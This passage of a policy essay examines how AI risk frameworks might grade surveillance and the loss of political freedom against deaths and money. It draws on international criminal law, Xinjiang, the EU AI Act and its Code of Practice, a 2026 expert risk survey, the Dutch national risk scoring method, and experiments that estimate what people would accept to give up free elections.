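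When the law ranks rights, it tends to treat surveillance as less serious than killing. Malgieri and Santos note that the European Court of Human Rights calls the right to life and the ban on torture the most fundamental provisions of its convention. The convention also lists rights that governments may not suspend even in an emergency, and privacy and free expression are not among them. Malgieri and Santos warn against reading a full hierarchy into this, but the case law still offers limited support for putting surveillance on the same level as mass death. Their parameters also can't be added up to give a severity level, because they want a person to weigh all the circumstances of each case.

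### Persecution and gravity in international criminal law

Criminal law sets a much higher threshold, and a government can meet it without killing anyone. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), persecution is a crime against humanity, like murder and extermination. Article 7 defines it as the intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights, contrary to international law, because of a group's identity. The group may be political, so a government could commit the crime against supporters of the opposition.

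Surveillance alone would rarely qualify as persecution under the Rome Statute. A prosecutor must show a widespread or systematic attack on civilians that follows a policy of a state or organisation. The persecution must also be connected with another crime in the Statute, such as torture or unlawful imprisonment. A police force that uses a model to choose which members of a minority to imprison could meet these conditions. A government that reads everybody's messages probably would not, because it singles out no group. The definition would therefore probably not cover the invented country once its whole population stops speaking out.

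In *Kupreškić* (2000), judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a loss of rights amounts to persecution only if it is a gross or blatant denial of a fundamental right, as grave as the other crimes against humanity. They also considered the cumulative effect of the acts. Their test compares lost rights directly with crimes such as murder, as a common severity scale must. But the judges relied on their own judgement in each case and gave no measure that a company could apply in advance.

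The ICC must also turn away cases that are not grave enough. To judge gravity, its prosecutors consider the scale, nature, manner and impact of the crimes, not just the number of deaths. In 2014 the prosecutor declined to investigate an Israeli raid on a flotilla bound for Gaza in which ten people had died, and she kept to that decision after judges asked her to reconsider. Two years later the court sentenced Ahmad al-Faqi al-Mahdi to nine years in prison for attacks on mausoleums and a mosque in Timbuktu, though he was not charged with killing anyone. The judges said that crimes against property are generally less grave than crimes against people, but they gave weight to what the buildings meant to the town. However, the ICC's gravity test is a condition for hearing a case, and the court does not assign levels to the crimes that pass it.

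### Xinjiang

The best-known case of mass surveillance combined with mass detention is Xinjiang, in north-west China. The authorities there monitored Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim groups through checkpoints, cameras, phone inspections, home visits and a police data platform. In an assessment published in August 2022, the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations, and that its arbitrary and discriminatory detention of these groups might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejected the findings and said the detention centres provided vocational training to prevent terrorism.

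The office based this conclusion on detention and the loss of other rights, without a death toll. It found large-scale arbitrary detention at least from 2017 to 2019 but could not confirm how many people the authorities had held. In 2018, a UN committee cited estimates ranging from tens of thousands to more than a million.

That uncertainty makes only a small difference on a rights scale. In the scoring system of Leslie and colleagues, loss of liberty gets 4 points for gravity, and the number of people affected adds more. The severity is 5 if the authorities detained 50,000 people and 6 if they detained more than a million. Monitoring of people who were not detained can be scored separately. More than 11 million Uyghurs live in the region, and an enduring loss of autonomy for that many people gets 3 points for gravity and 2 for the number affected, for a severity of 5. Under OpenAI's older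 definition, the outcome would depend on how many detainees suffered grave injury, which is even harder for outsiders to establish.

The Xinjiang case is weaker evidence about what the technology contributed, because the detentions account for much of the severity and the authorities also relied on officials who visited people's homes. Deriving a capability threshold from the case would require an estimate of how much smaller the campaign would have been without the data platform, and the UN office did not attempt one.

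The finding had little effect on those responsible. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against holding a debate on the assessment. The ICC's prosecutors had already said in 2020 that they could not proceed on the complaint they had received, because China is not a member and the alleged crimes had taken place largely on its territory. The United States did restrict imports, under a law that presumes goods from Xinjiang were made with forced labour. In August 2024 the UN office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised were still in place.

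So governments had a grave assessment from the responsible UN body but no commitment to act on it. A frontier framework is meant to provide that commitment by setting the response before anyone knows which customer or country will be involved.

### The EU's definitions and the Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, which also bans some surveillance practices outright, harm to fundamental rights can make a risk from advanced AI models systemic even without any deaths. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models, can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact may result from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

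The Act's definition of a serious incident covers a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It also covers any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "serious" is missing from that last item, so the definition as written would include a minor breach.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the Act. The Code gives them two days to report disrupted infrastructure, ten to report a death, and fifteen to report a breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to health. These deadlines roughly rank the incidents, with a breach of rights below a death, though they may reflect urgency more than severity.

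The drafters disagreed with much of civil society about how far the Code should cover rights. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks every signatory would have to assess. In the third draft, in March 2025, the drafters moved it and other risks to fundamental rights to a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament protested that the Act made no such distinction. Industry groups wanted a short list of risks that arise from a model's most advanced abilities, arguing that harm to rights mostly depends on how a customer uses a model.

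The final text of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a compromise. Signatories must always assess the four risks that OpenAI's compliance framework covers, including cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, and consider risks to fundamental rights and society, such as those to privacy, free expression and democratic processes. A signatory therefore cannot ignore surveillance, but it decides whether the risk is systemic, and the Code contains no severity level for it to apply.

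A developer can adopt a code that mentions fundamental rights and still have no severity tier for violating them, as OpenAI's compliance framework shows. OpenAI lists only the four compulsory risks in it and gives no reason for leaving out surveillance. Under loss of control, it includes anything a model does on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, but the list omits unlawful surveillance.

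### Comparing a lost right with an epidemic

A rights scale can establish that surveillance is severe and rank cases within one country. To serve a frontier framework, it should also be able to compare those cases with other disasters. The table uses Leslie and colleagues' points for both the ranking and the comparison, with the invented country and three epidemics as examples. The gravity levels are one plausible reading, and for the epidemics only the dead count as affected.

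| Case | Gravity | Numbers | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state reads the messages of 20 million adults for a year, until a court stops it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The monitoring continues and does enduring damage to political life | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| The monitoring helps to end free elections and independent courts | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Police jail 200 protest organisers without trial | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| An epidemic kills 9,000 people | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
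| An epidemic kills 2 million people | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| An epidemic kills 200 million people | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The first three rows are in a sensible order. Most people would agree that monitoring is worse if it lasts, and worse still if it helps to end free elections. An assessor can reach this order without putting a price on freedom, and can explain it to the people affected.

The comparison with epidemics fails. Jailing 200 people scores the same as 9,000 deaths, because both are catastrophic and both fall in the lowest band for number of people affected. At the top of the scale, the end of elections in one country scores the same as 2 million deaths or 200 million. OpenAI's severity threshold may be too narrow, but it would not give jailing 200 people the same rating as 9,000 deaths.

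The points also imply an exchange rate between harms. Killing 10,000 people scores 4.5, and so does an enduring loss of autonomy for a million. One step in gravity therefore counts about as much as a hundredfold increase in the number of people affected. Leslie and colleagues never propose such a rate. They describe the numbers as ordinal, deny that human rights have a predetermined order, and say that risks to those rights cannot be reduced to a cost-benefit calculation. Their index is for deciding which projects need closer study, and using it to compare political repression with a pandemic would be a misuse.

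Some of the faults are easy to fix. Extra bands above a million people would separate the two larger epidemics, and a lower level for short imprisonment would cover the 200 organisers. But someone would still have to decide how many deaths are as bad as the end of free elections for 20 million adults, because the UN's criteria of scale, scope and irremediability do not determine this.

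## Scales that set political harm beside deaths

Whoever designs a severity scale can build into it a decision about how many deaths are as bad as the end of free elections. They draw up a single set of levels, say from 1 to 5, and give each kind of harm its own column. Each cell contains an anchor, the example or figure that defines that level for that harm. If the anchors for level 4 are 1,000 deaths and a cancelled national election, an assessor has to treat the two as equally severe.

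A useful anchor for a severity level describes something that people could recognise if it happened. The anchors in the gravity table by Leslie and colleagues roughly meet this standard, except the one for harm to democracy, which is circular.

The order within a column is usually easy to defend. A hundred deaths are worse than ten, and a stolen election is worse than a campaign of false rumours. It is much harder to show that two anchors in the same row are equally bad, because the designers have to compare different kinds of harm. The levels only rank outcomes, so a level 5 harm might be twice or a thousand times as bad as a level 4 harm.

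### From incident reports to severity levels

AI researchers built one such scale in stages. Its columns come from Hoffmann and Frase's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. Hoffmann and Frase call a harm tangible if an outsider can observe and verify it, such as a death, an injury or lost money. They call it intangible if nobody can observe it directly, although its effects may be visible. They class violations of privacy, civil rights and democratic norms as intangible.

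Hoffmann and Frase separated tangible from intangible harm partly because people agree more about tangible harm. CSET's annotators identified deaths most consistently and disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. For example, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball, and it was debatable whether this had harmed anyone. Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future work.

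Their test of causation also makes political harm harder to include. They count something as an AI harm only if it would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. A wrongful arrest after a mistaken face match could pass this test, but twenty extra years of one-party rule probably could not, because so many other actors contribute to it.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) added the missing levels. Simon Mylius, then a fellow at GovAI, wanted to rate every case in the database automatically, so he applied a severity scale to ten categories of harm based on CSET's. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet first summarised each case and listed the harms. It then rated their severity in a separate step, without the commentary in the original reports, which had led to errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of cases had a rating one or two levels away from a human's.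 These differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers, and CSET's annotators had also disagreed about harms that depend on wording.

Mylius offered the scale as a measure of severity within each category and said he was not claiming that a level was equally bad in every category. The scale could therefore show that one privacy violation was worse than another, but not that a privacy violation was as bad as an epidemic.

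The AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, on a website hosted by MIT, now has 13 categories, including psychological harm and harm to people's knowledge of the world. Because the tracker covers individual incidents, it leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs. It would largely miss chilling effects for the same reason.

### The anchors in the 2026 expert survey

Saeri, Graham and colleagues adapted the CSET categories and Mylius's levels to compare 24 AI risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The team, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, asked experts about harm over five years rather than in single incidents, so the study could cover slow political change. MIT FutureTech, a research group involved in the study, published the definitions for all ten kinds of harm. The table gives the top three levels for five of them.

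| Harm | Level 3, substantial | Level 4, severe | Level 5, catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 1 to 99 casualties | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence |
| Financial loss | $1 million to $100 million | $100 million to $10 billion | $100 billion to more than $10 trillion |
| Human and civil rights | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands | Systematic violations to near-total suppression, affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | Complete abolition of rights, up to a global human rights catastrophe |
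| Democratic norms | Systematic voter suppression and undermining of democratic institutions | Breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |
| Privacy | Breach of identifiable data affecting up to 1 million people | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

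If an outcome involved several kinds of harm, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of those harms reached. This rule makes sense only if a given level is equally severe for every kind of harm, which Mylius had declined to claim. Otherwise, the harm with the highest level may not be the worst one.

### What the experts estimated

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. They rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings.

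For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In one, governments and organisations continued as before, with no additional measures against AI risks. In the other, governments and organisations took pragmatic, cost-effective measures, which Saeri and colleagues did not specify in more detail.

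With no additional measures, the experts gave power centralization an average 18 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent. They gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks 21 per cent, with an interval of 15.1 to 27.5. With pragmatic measures, the averages fell to 11 and 12 per cent. The intervals overlap too much to justify ranking power centralization below the weapons and cyberattacks that frontier frameworks already cover.

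The 18 per cent figure covers more than the chance of a dictatorship, because Saeri and colleagues defined power centralization as the concentration of power and resources among those who own or have access to powerful AI, leading to an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A monopoly that cost everyone else $100 billion would reach level 5 without any change of government. They acknowledge that some experts may have focused on financial harm because it is easier to quantify.

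Surveillance falls under another of the 24 risks, "disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale", which was not among the five with the highest average severity. With pragmatic measures, its chance of catastrophe must have been between 5 and 10 per cent, since all 24 risks stayed at 5 per cent or more and it was not one of the five that exceeded 10. When each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most, 22.1 per cent chose it, compared with 23.5 per cent for power centralization and 26.8 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. We can't tell how much of this concern was about surveillance, since an expert worried only about fake news would have picked the same category. Saeri and colleagues shorten its name to "disinformation & influence" in their charts.

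All of these percentages may be too high. The participants were specialists in the risks they rated, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. If the bias is similar for every risk, comparisons between risks are more reliable than the percentages themselves. But Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about power centralization than about risks such as cybercrime, where experts can start from past cases.

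### Comparing the anchors with one another

On this scale, an authoritarian takeover of a country is a level 4 harm, and so is a data breach that affects slightly more than a million people. Companies have breaches that large every year, often with no worse result than some fraud and a lot of spam. Few people would consider that as bad as the end of democracy in a country. Level 4 also covers the collapse of privacy across a whole society, so the rating does not distinguish a company's data breach from the harms of a police state.

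The anchor for deaths is just as broad. Level 4 covers about 100 to a million deaths, a factor of 10,000, while the financial losses in the same level span a factor of 100. An expert who rates a takeover at level 4 could therefore consider it as bad as about 100 deaths or as bad as a million.

The privacy column can also reverse the order of political harms by placing surveillance above the dictatorship it helps to create. A government that reads every message in the invented country of 20 million adults has arguably created a total surveillance state, which is level 5. If it then abolishes free elections, the takeover is level 4 under democratic norms, unless it counts as lock-in. A single total surveillance state is enough for level 5, but a collapse of democracy has to be global to reach that level.

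Saeri and colleagues have doubts about the top row, saying that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. A 1 per cent chance of lock-in would be as bad as 10,000 expected deaths at the lower figure and a million at the higher. They don't argue for either figure, and the right one depends heavily on how long a locked-in regime lasts. They tested the scale beforehand with six experts and think that agreement on the levels would need a separate Delphi study.

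Financial losses between $10 billion and $100 billion do not fall into any level. The catastrophic level originally began at $10 billion, but the pilot test showed that this was too low, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but did not extend level 4, the severe level, beyond $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion therefore had to choose between severe and catastrophic.

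The change also meant that authoritarian lock-in shared a level with a loss of $100 billion instead of $10 billion, although nobody had changed their mind about lock-in. If $10 billion losses are too common to count as catastrophic, breaches affecting a million people are surely too common to share a level with the fall of a democracy.

The scale avoids one fault of the points system by Leslie and colleagues, which gave the jailing of 200 protest organisers the same score as 9,000 deaths. Because the scale's rights column includes numbers of people, the arrests would probably be level 2, which covers severe restrictions on the rights of thousands, and 9,000 deaths would be level 4. However, an epidemic that kills 2 million people and one that kills 200 million are both level 5, the top level.

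### How the Netherlands grades damage to democracy

The Dutch government has more experience with scales with several columns. *National Risk Assessment in The Netherlands* (Wijnmalen and Pruyt, 2009) explains that in 2007 the government approved a security strategy based on multi-criteria analysis, in which assessors score each threat on several criteria and combine the results. The ANV, a network of analysts from research institutes and the two Dutch intelligence services, now does this work.

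ANV's *Leidraad risicobeoordeling Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022) is a scoring guide with 18 criteria and five classes, from A (limited) to E (catastrophic). ANV used it for its *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2023), which has a chapter on foreign subversion of the democratic constitutional system. The Dutch government had planned an update for early 2026. In June 2026, its *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) still referred to the assessment behind the government's 2023 security strategy as part of the government-wide framework.

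One criterion covers damage to the democratic legal order. Instead of describing a typical event for each class, ANV asks about five indicators:

- the work of elected representatives
- public administration
- the police and other bodies responsible for public order and security
- independent courts
- the rights and freedoms in the constitution and the law

An assessor decides whether the damage to each indicator is absent, limited or considerable. Only structural damage counts, not isolated incidents, but its effects may appear later. Damage to the courts is considerable if, for example, it affects a large share of judges, or if parliament takes decisions that conflict with the separation of powers. Damage to rights is considerable if parliament approves the loss of rights, or if part of the government makes them impossible to exercise in a substantial area.

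The assessor then gives the damage an overall grade. It is considerable if at least half the affected indicators have considerable damage, limited if none do, and medium otherwise. The class depends on this grade and on how many indicators are affected.

| Class | Deaths | Costs over five years | Damage to the democratic legal order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fewer than 10 | Under €50 million | Limited, 1 or 2 indicators |
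| B | 10 to 100 | €50 million to €500 million | Limited, 3 or 4 indicators |
| C | 100 to 1,000 | €500 million to €5 billion | Limited, all 5; medium, 3 or 4; or considerable, 1 or 2 |
| D | 1,000 to 10,000 | €5 billion to €50 billion | Medium, all 5; or considerable, 3 or 4 |
| E | More than 10,000 | More than €50 billion | Considerable, all 5; or 4 indicators, each with considerable damage |

Limited damage moves up one class if it lasts more than six months on every affected indicator.

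Two assessors who agree about the facts should arrive at the same class, but they might not agree on whether those facts amount to "authoritarian takeover". The method also covers slow damage that injures nobody. ANV's list of ways rights can suffer includes a climate of fear and intimidation, which is a fair description of a chilling effect.

But a government can get a lower class by leaving some institutions intact. A regime that ended free elections, took over the courts and abolished free speech would do considerable damage to three indicators, which is class D. To reach class E, it would also have to do considerable damage to the civil service or the police. A well-run dictatorship with honest tax offices might therefore score lower than a chaotic one, although it would probably be harder to remove. The method also adjusts for duration only through the extra class for limited damage,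 so considerable damage to the courts gets the same class whether it lasts two years or fifty.

ANV measures deaths, but its guide describes the criteria for social and political stability as predictors of possible consequences for society rather than measurable units. Still, when ANV added the international legal order as a sixth national interest, its analysts asked in a 2019 note how to keep scores for it in balance with those for the other five.

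### Foreign intruders and domestic surveillance

ANV already treats some intrusions as catastrophic even if nobody dies. If a foreign state breaks into computer systems at a large share of the country's vital providers for political reasons, the intrusion is class E whatever the intruder does with the access, or class D if the victims have some means of ending it. If a foreign power occupies an allied country to take lasting control of its institutions, that is also class E, with no minimum number of deaths.

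Domestic surveillance gets a lower class. If the Dutch state secretly read everyone's messages for a year, the damage to rights might be limited, which would be class A, or B after six months. If parliament had approved the monitoring, the damage would be considerable, which would be class C. A foreign power's takeover of a country's institutions would be catastrophic by definition, while a takeover by a domestic government would have to damage four or five indicators to reach that level.

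The difference may arise because national risk assessments are mainly meant to prepare the state for threats. ANV's criterion covers abuses by parts of government, and its examples include a coup. But the agencies that might carry out the surveillance belong to the network that would grade it, and a government that had ended free elections would be unlikely to publish an honest assessment of the damage. The method is more promising for a developer or an outside regulator, who could apply the five indicators to any country. ANV also has a separate criterion for human rights violations anywhere in the world, which gives extra weight to civil and political rights.

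Applied to the invented country, the Dutch method and the expert survey's scale agree on some cases and differ widely on others.

| Case | Survey scale | Dutch class |
|---|---|---|
| The state reads the messages of 20 million adults for a year, until a court stops it | 4, or 5 as a total surveillance state | B, or C if parliament approved it |
| Free elections and independent courts come to an end, along with free speech | 4, or 5 if it counts as lock-in | D |
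| An epidemic kills 9,000 people | 4 | D |
| An epidemic kills 2 million people | 5 | E |

On the basic readings, both methods put the end of free elections on the same level as 9,000 deaths. Their agreement is weak support for that comparison, because level 4 would also include 200 deaths or 900,000. Their disagreement about monitoring is more informative. In the survey, the number of people whose privacy suffers can be enough for level 4, whereas in ANV the level depends on whether the monitoring has damaged institutions or stopped people from using their rights. A developer that wants to grade political harm rather than privacy itself would do better to follow ANV.

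### Other governments and the price of a death

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection also grades damage to democratic values and to the state's capacity to govern, alongside harm to life and health, nature and culture, the economy, and social stability. Britain's National Risk Register also has five levels of impact, but no separate measure for democratic institutions. Its catastrophic level begins at 1,000 deaths, a tenth of the Dutch threshold.

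ANV assigns no monetary value to damage to democracy, but its boundaries imply one for deaths. Ten deaths correspond to €50 million and 10,000 deaths to €50 billion, so the rate is €5 million per death at every level. The table makes the same calculation for other scales, using the threshold for each scale's highest level or, for OpenAI, the threshold for severe harm. Vague figures again take their lowest plausible value, so "tens of billions" means 20 billion.

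| Scale | Deaths | Money | Money per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | 2,000, including grave injuries | $200 billion | $100 million |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| Britain's National Risk Register | 1,000 | £20 billion | £20 million |
| The Dutch scoring guide | 10,000 | €50 billion | €5 million |
| The 2026 expert survey | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

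The highest rate is about a thousand times the lowest. The survey's scale is also internally inconsistent, since its boundary between levels 3 and 4 implies about $1 million per death. People have more practice comparing deaths and money than any other harms. If the anchors for those two can disagree this much, the placement of authoritarian lock-in in the same row deserves little confidence until someone gives reasons for it.

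Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection makes the comparison explicit. It counts loss of confidence in the state and its institutions as a kind of damage, converts damage that has no market price into Swiss francs, and adds up the total for each disaster. Critics can dispute each conversion value, whereas on the other scales they first have to work out what the values are.

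## Converting lost freedom into money, lives or welfare

A developer that knows only that two harms share a severity level can't tell whether ten years without elections are ten times as bad as one year, or how long a delay to accept to make a police state less likely. A common unit, such as the francs in the Swiss method, would let the developer calculate both.

Economists already value deaths for public policy, using what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying, so nobody has to price their own certain death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. A government can use that figure to decide which dangerous junctions to rebuild. Researchers have tried to value political freedom similarly, by asking what people would accept in exchange for it and by measuring what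 happens to a country's output or welfare without it.

To set a dollar figure beside a death toll, a developer would also need a dollar value for each death. The values implied by existing thresholds range from $100,000 per death in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues to $100 million in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, though nobody presented them as the value of a life. California's SB 53 implies $20 million. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes the threshold in laws of this kind as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, so the value for deaths alone would be higher.

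### What people want in exchange for free elections

In a choice experiment, people pick between invented options that differ in several ways, and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature matters. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, showed seven pairs of invented societies to about 2,000 people in each of Brazil, France and the United States. The societies differed at random in whether people chose the government in free elections. They also differed in public health insurance, inequality, average income, how people got ahead, and the income the respondent would have there. Respondents chose one society from each pair and rated both.

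To put a price on elections, the researchers divided how much free elections raised a society's rating by how much an extra average income raised it. By this measure, Brazilians would want an extra 168 per cent of the average national income to give up elections, Americans 219 per cent and the French 236 per cent. Incomes would have to rise further, by about 400 per cent in Brazil and France and 500 per cent in the United States, before most people preferred the society without elections.

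The incomes in the experiment ranged from 0.8 to 1.25 times the national average, so a tripled income is an extrapolation far beyond any offer respondents saw. French respondents also wanted 200 per cent of the average income to give up public health insurance, which would make abolishing it nearly as severe as ending French democracy. Few advocates of a severity level for lost freedom would welcome that implication.

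Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2026), in *The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World*, ran a similar experiment in eight countries in spring 2025. They offered incomes from about a third to almost three times the average and added street safety as a feature. The price for Americans fell by about half, to 119 per cent for the median respondent, or roughly 100 per cent on the ratings used in 2023.

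Both parts of the ratio changed between the two experiments. Elections raised the chance that an American chose a society by more than 50 percentage points in the older experiment and by about 25 in the newer one. An extra average income raised it by about 10 points in the older experiment and by 20 to 30 in the newer one. Americans may have become less attached to elections, but the new design could also explain the drop, because respondents also had to consider crime and saw much larger differences in income.

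### From a survey answer to a whole country

Suppose the invented country's 20 million adults earn an average of $10,000 a year. If each would want that much each year to give up free elections, the loss is $200 billion a year, the lowest reading of OpenAI's threshold. The table shows the loss at the median price from each of the eight countries in the newer experiment.

| Where the respondents lived | Price of elections, as a share of average income | Loss per year in the invented country | Months until the loss reaches $200 billion |
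|---|---|---|---|
| China (cities) | 27% | $54 billion | 44 |
| Singapore | 41% | $82 billion | 29 |
| India (cities) | 46% | $92 billion | 26 |
| Philippines | 67% | $134 billion | 18 |
| South Africa | 80% | $160 billion | 15 |
| Mexico | 90% | $180 billion | 13 |
| United States | 119% | $238 billion | 10 |
| Argentina | 170% | $340 billion | 7 |

The loss reaches OpenAI's figure within four years at each of these prices. This compares only size, because OpenAI's definition covers economic damage, and a regulator would be unlikely to accept a survey price as damage in that sense.

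The result also depends on how large and rich the country is. For a million adults who each earn $2,000 a year, the loss at the Chinese price would be $540 million a year and would take 370 years to reach $200 billion. Adjusted for purchasing power, the 2023 price was $2,141 a month in Brazil and $13,165 in the United States, so an American's vote would count six times as much as a Brazilian's on a scale in dollars.

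Most of that difference arises because an extra dollar matters less to people with high incomes. In the 2026 experiment, elections affected people's choices about equally whether the society offered them a low or a high income, but those offered a high income needed more dollars to make up for losing elections. A scale could correct for this by counting years of average income instead of dollars.

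Converting the dollars into deaths adds far more uncertainty than pricing elections does. At the South African price, a year without elections in the invented country costs $160 billion. That is as bad as 1,600 deaths at OpenAI's implied rate, 8,000 at California's and 1.6 million at the expert survey's. The prices of elections in the table differ by a factor of about six, and the prices of a death by a factor of 1,000.

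The totals become hard to believe for a real, rich country. The median American price is $7,140 a month, or about $23 trillion a year for some 265 million adults. The 2023 estimate would make it $42 trillion, more than the American economy produces in a year. Nobody could pay such a sum, so it makes sense only as compensation that people would demand. Their incomes don't limit that demand as they limit what people would pay, which is how the junction example arrived at $10 million for a prevented death. A scale that compared the two kinds of price directly would exaggerate the value of freedom relative to life.

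These prices are also for giving up elections, whereas surveillance usually damages privacy, speech and association first. People tend to ask for much less to give up a single liberty, such as the right to demonstrate, but they may value all the liberties together more than elections. If a government removed these liberties one at a time, an assessor who priced each loss separately would miss most of the total.

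### Trading liberties for safety

Income may be the wrong thing to offer people in exchange for freedom when measuring how much they value it. PoliSciData summarises an experiment in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States in which many people were willing to give up elections to avoid living in a dangerous society, but not to gain wealth.

The 2026 experiment makes it possible to express the value of elections in safety instead of money. Adserà and colleagues measured safety by how often people are afraid to walk alone at night. In most countries, one more safe day in every hundred was worth about 2 per cent of the average monthly income. Mexican respondents would therefore give up elections for about 45 more safe days in every hundred, and Chinese respondents for about 14. The Mexican figure is roughly the difference between a place where people are frequently afraid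 and one where they rarely are.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to comparing liberty with life. It uses about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries to study how willing people were to sacrifice civil liberties for health security during the Covid-19 pandemic. A one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity, roughly the gap between an average person and someone more worried than five people in six, increased this willingness by 68 to 83 per cent of the difference between the average Chinese and the average American citizen.

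A fixed conversion rate is hard to set because the value people put on freedom changes with circumstances. Governments often propose new surveillance after an attack or during an epidemic, when fear would make the loss of liberty look small in a survey. Hope can have a similar effect. *Elections Without Constraints?* (Neundorf, Dahlum and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 35,000 people in 32 countries. Elections still mattered to participants, but many responded to the idea that a strong leader without constraints would bring prosperity.

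A change in the value people place on freedom can be reasonable, because protection is worth more when the danger is greater. In an early version of their study, Alsan and colleagues found that people's willingness to give up liberties responded to perceived health risk about as strongly later in the pandemic as at the start. Participants' answers also matched their behaviour to some extent, correlating with donations, petitions and demand for contact-tracing apps.

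A developer could reasonably base the value it places on lost liberty on years without a crisis, and say so. It would still not know how many deaths to treat as equivalent to a year of lost liberty, because a share of the gap between China and the United States does not provide that number. Pandemic restrictions are also meant to be temporary, so people who accept them have not agreed to lose the same liberties permanently.

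### Lost output and the prosperous autocracy

Another approach measures what a country loses economically, rather than what its people say they want. V-Dem (2023), a research institute that rates democracy around the world, reports that GDP per head is 20 percentage points higher after 25 years in countries that become democratic than in countries that stay autocracies.

Economists dispute estimates of this kind. Democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, and the indices researchers use to classify them contain errors. Countries also often become democratic during an economic slump, so a researcher can mistake the recovery for an effect of democracy. The evidence that democracy raises economic growth has been less consistent than the evidence that it reduces infant mortality.

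Suppose the estimate is right and also applies in reverse. The invented country produces $200 billion a year as an autocracy, and democracy would have raised this in equal steps to $240 billion by the 25th year. The country forgoes about $520 billion over the 25 years, and its cumulative loss passes $200 billion in the 16th year. Pricing the lost freedom at one full average income gives $5 trillion for the same period, nearly ten times as much.

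An analyst could add the two amounts with little double counting, because Adserà and colleagues varied income separately from elections. Their price for elections therefore assumes that the respondent's income stays the same. By this estimate, lost output is a small part of the harm.

A capable government can take away freedom without reducing economic output. If a regime ended free elections and the economy grew as fast as before, a measure based on output would record no harm, and if growth sped up it would record a benefit. Surveillance makes this case more likely, because a government that can arrest 200 organisers in advance doesn't have to shut down a city to stop their march.

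Economic output can add to an estimate of political harm, but it can't replace one. Defenders of the economic measure can argue that prosperity is less secure under autocracy. According to V-Dem, 28 per cent of autocracies had negative growth rates between 1990 and 2009, compared with 7 per cent of democracies, and East Germany's secret police seem to have done economic damage that outlasted them. But these are averages, and a severity scale has to grade particular cases.

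### Healthy years and life satisfaction

A measure of welfare could capture harm in a rich autocracy. Health economists count a year in full health as 1 and a year of illness as less than 1, which lets them add early deaths and disabilities in health-adjusted life years. If a year without political freedom were worth 0.99 of a free one, the 20 million adults would lose 200,000 of these years annually. That would equal 5,000 deaths a year, if each person who died lost 40 healthy years. At a value of 0.95, the loss would equal 25,000 deaths a year.

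Both weights are invented, and the result depends entirely on them. Health economists developed their weights for illness and have no accepted weight for political freedom. Choosing 0.99 instead of 0.999 would multiply the estimated harm by ten, and hardly anyone could say from experience which weight was right.

Surveys of life satisfaction, in which people in many countries rate their lives from 0 to 10, might supply a weight for lost freedom. But freer countries also tend to be richer and healthier, which makes the effect of freedom hard to isolate. People who think the state is listening also have a reason to say they are content. Early deaths are easier to count, and democracies are on average better at preventing them. A developer could include those deaths in its estimate, but it would again be grading lost freedom by the number of deaths it causes.

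### Whether people who have lost freedom can price it

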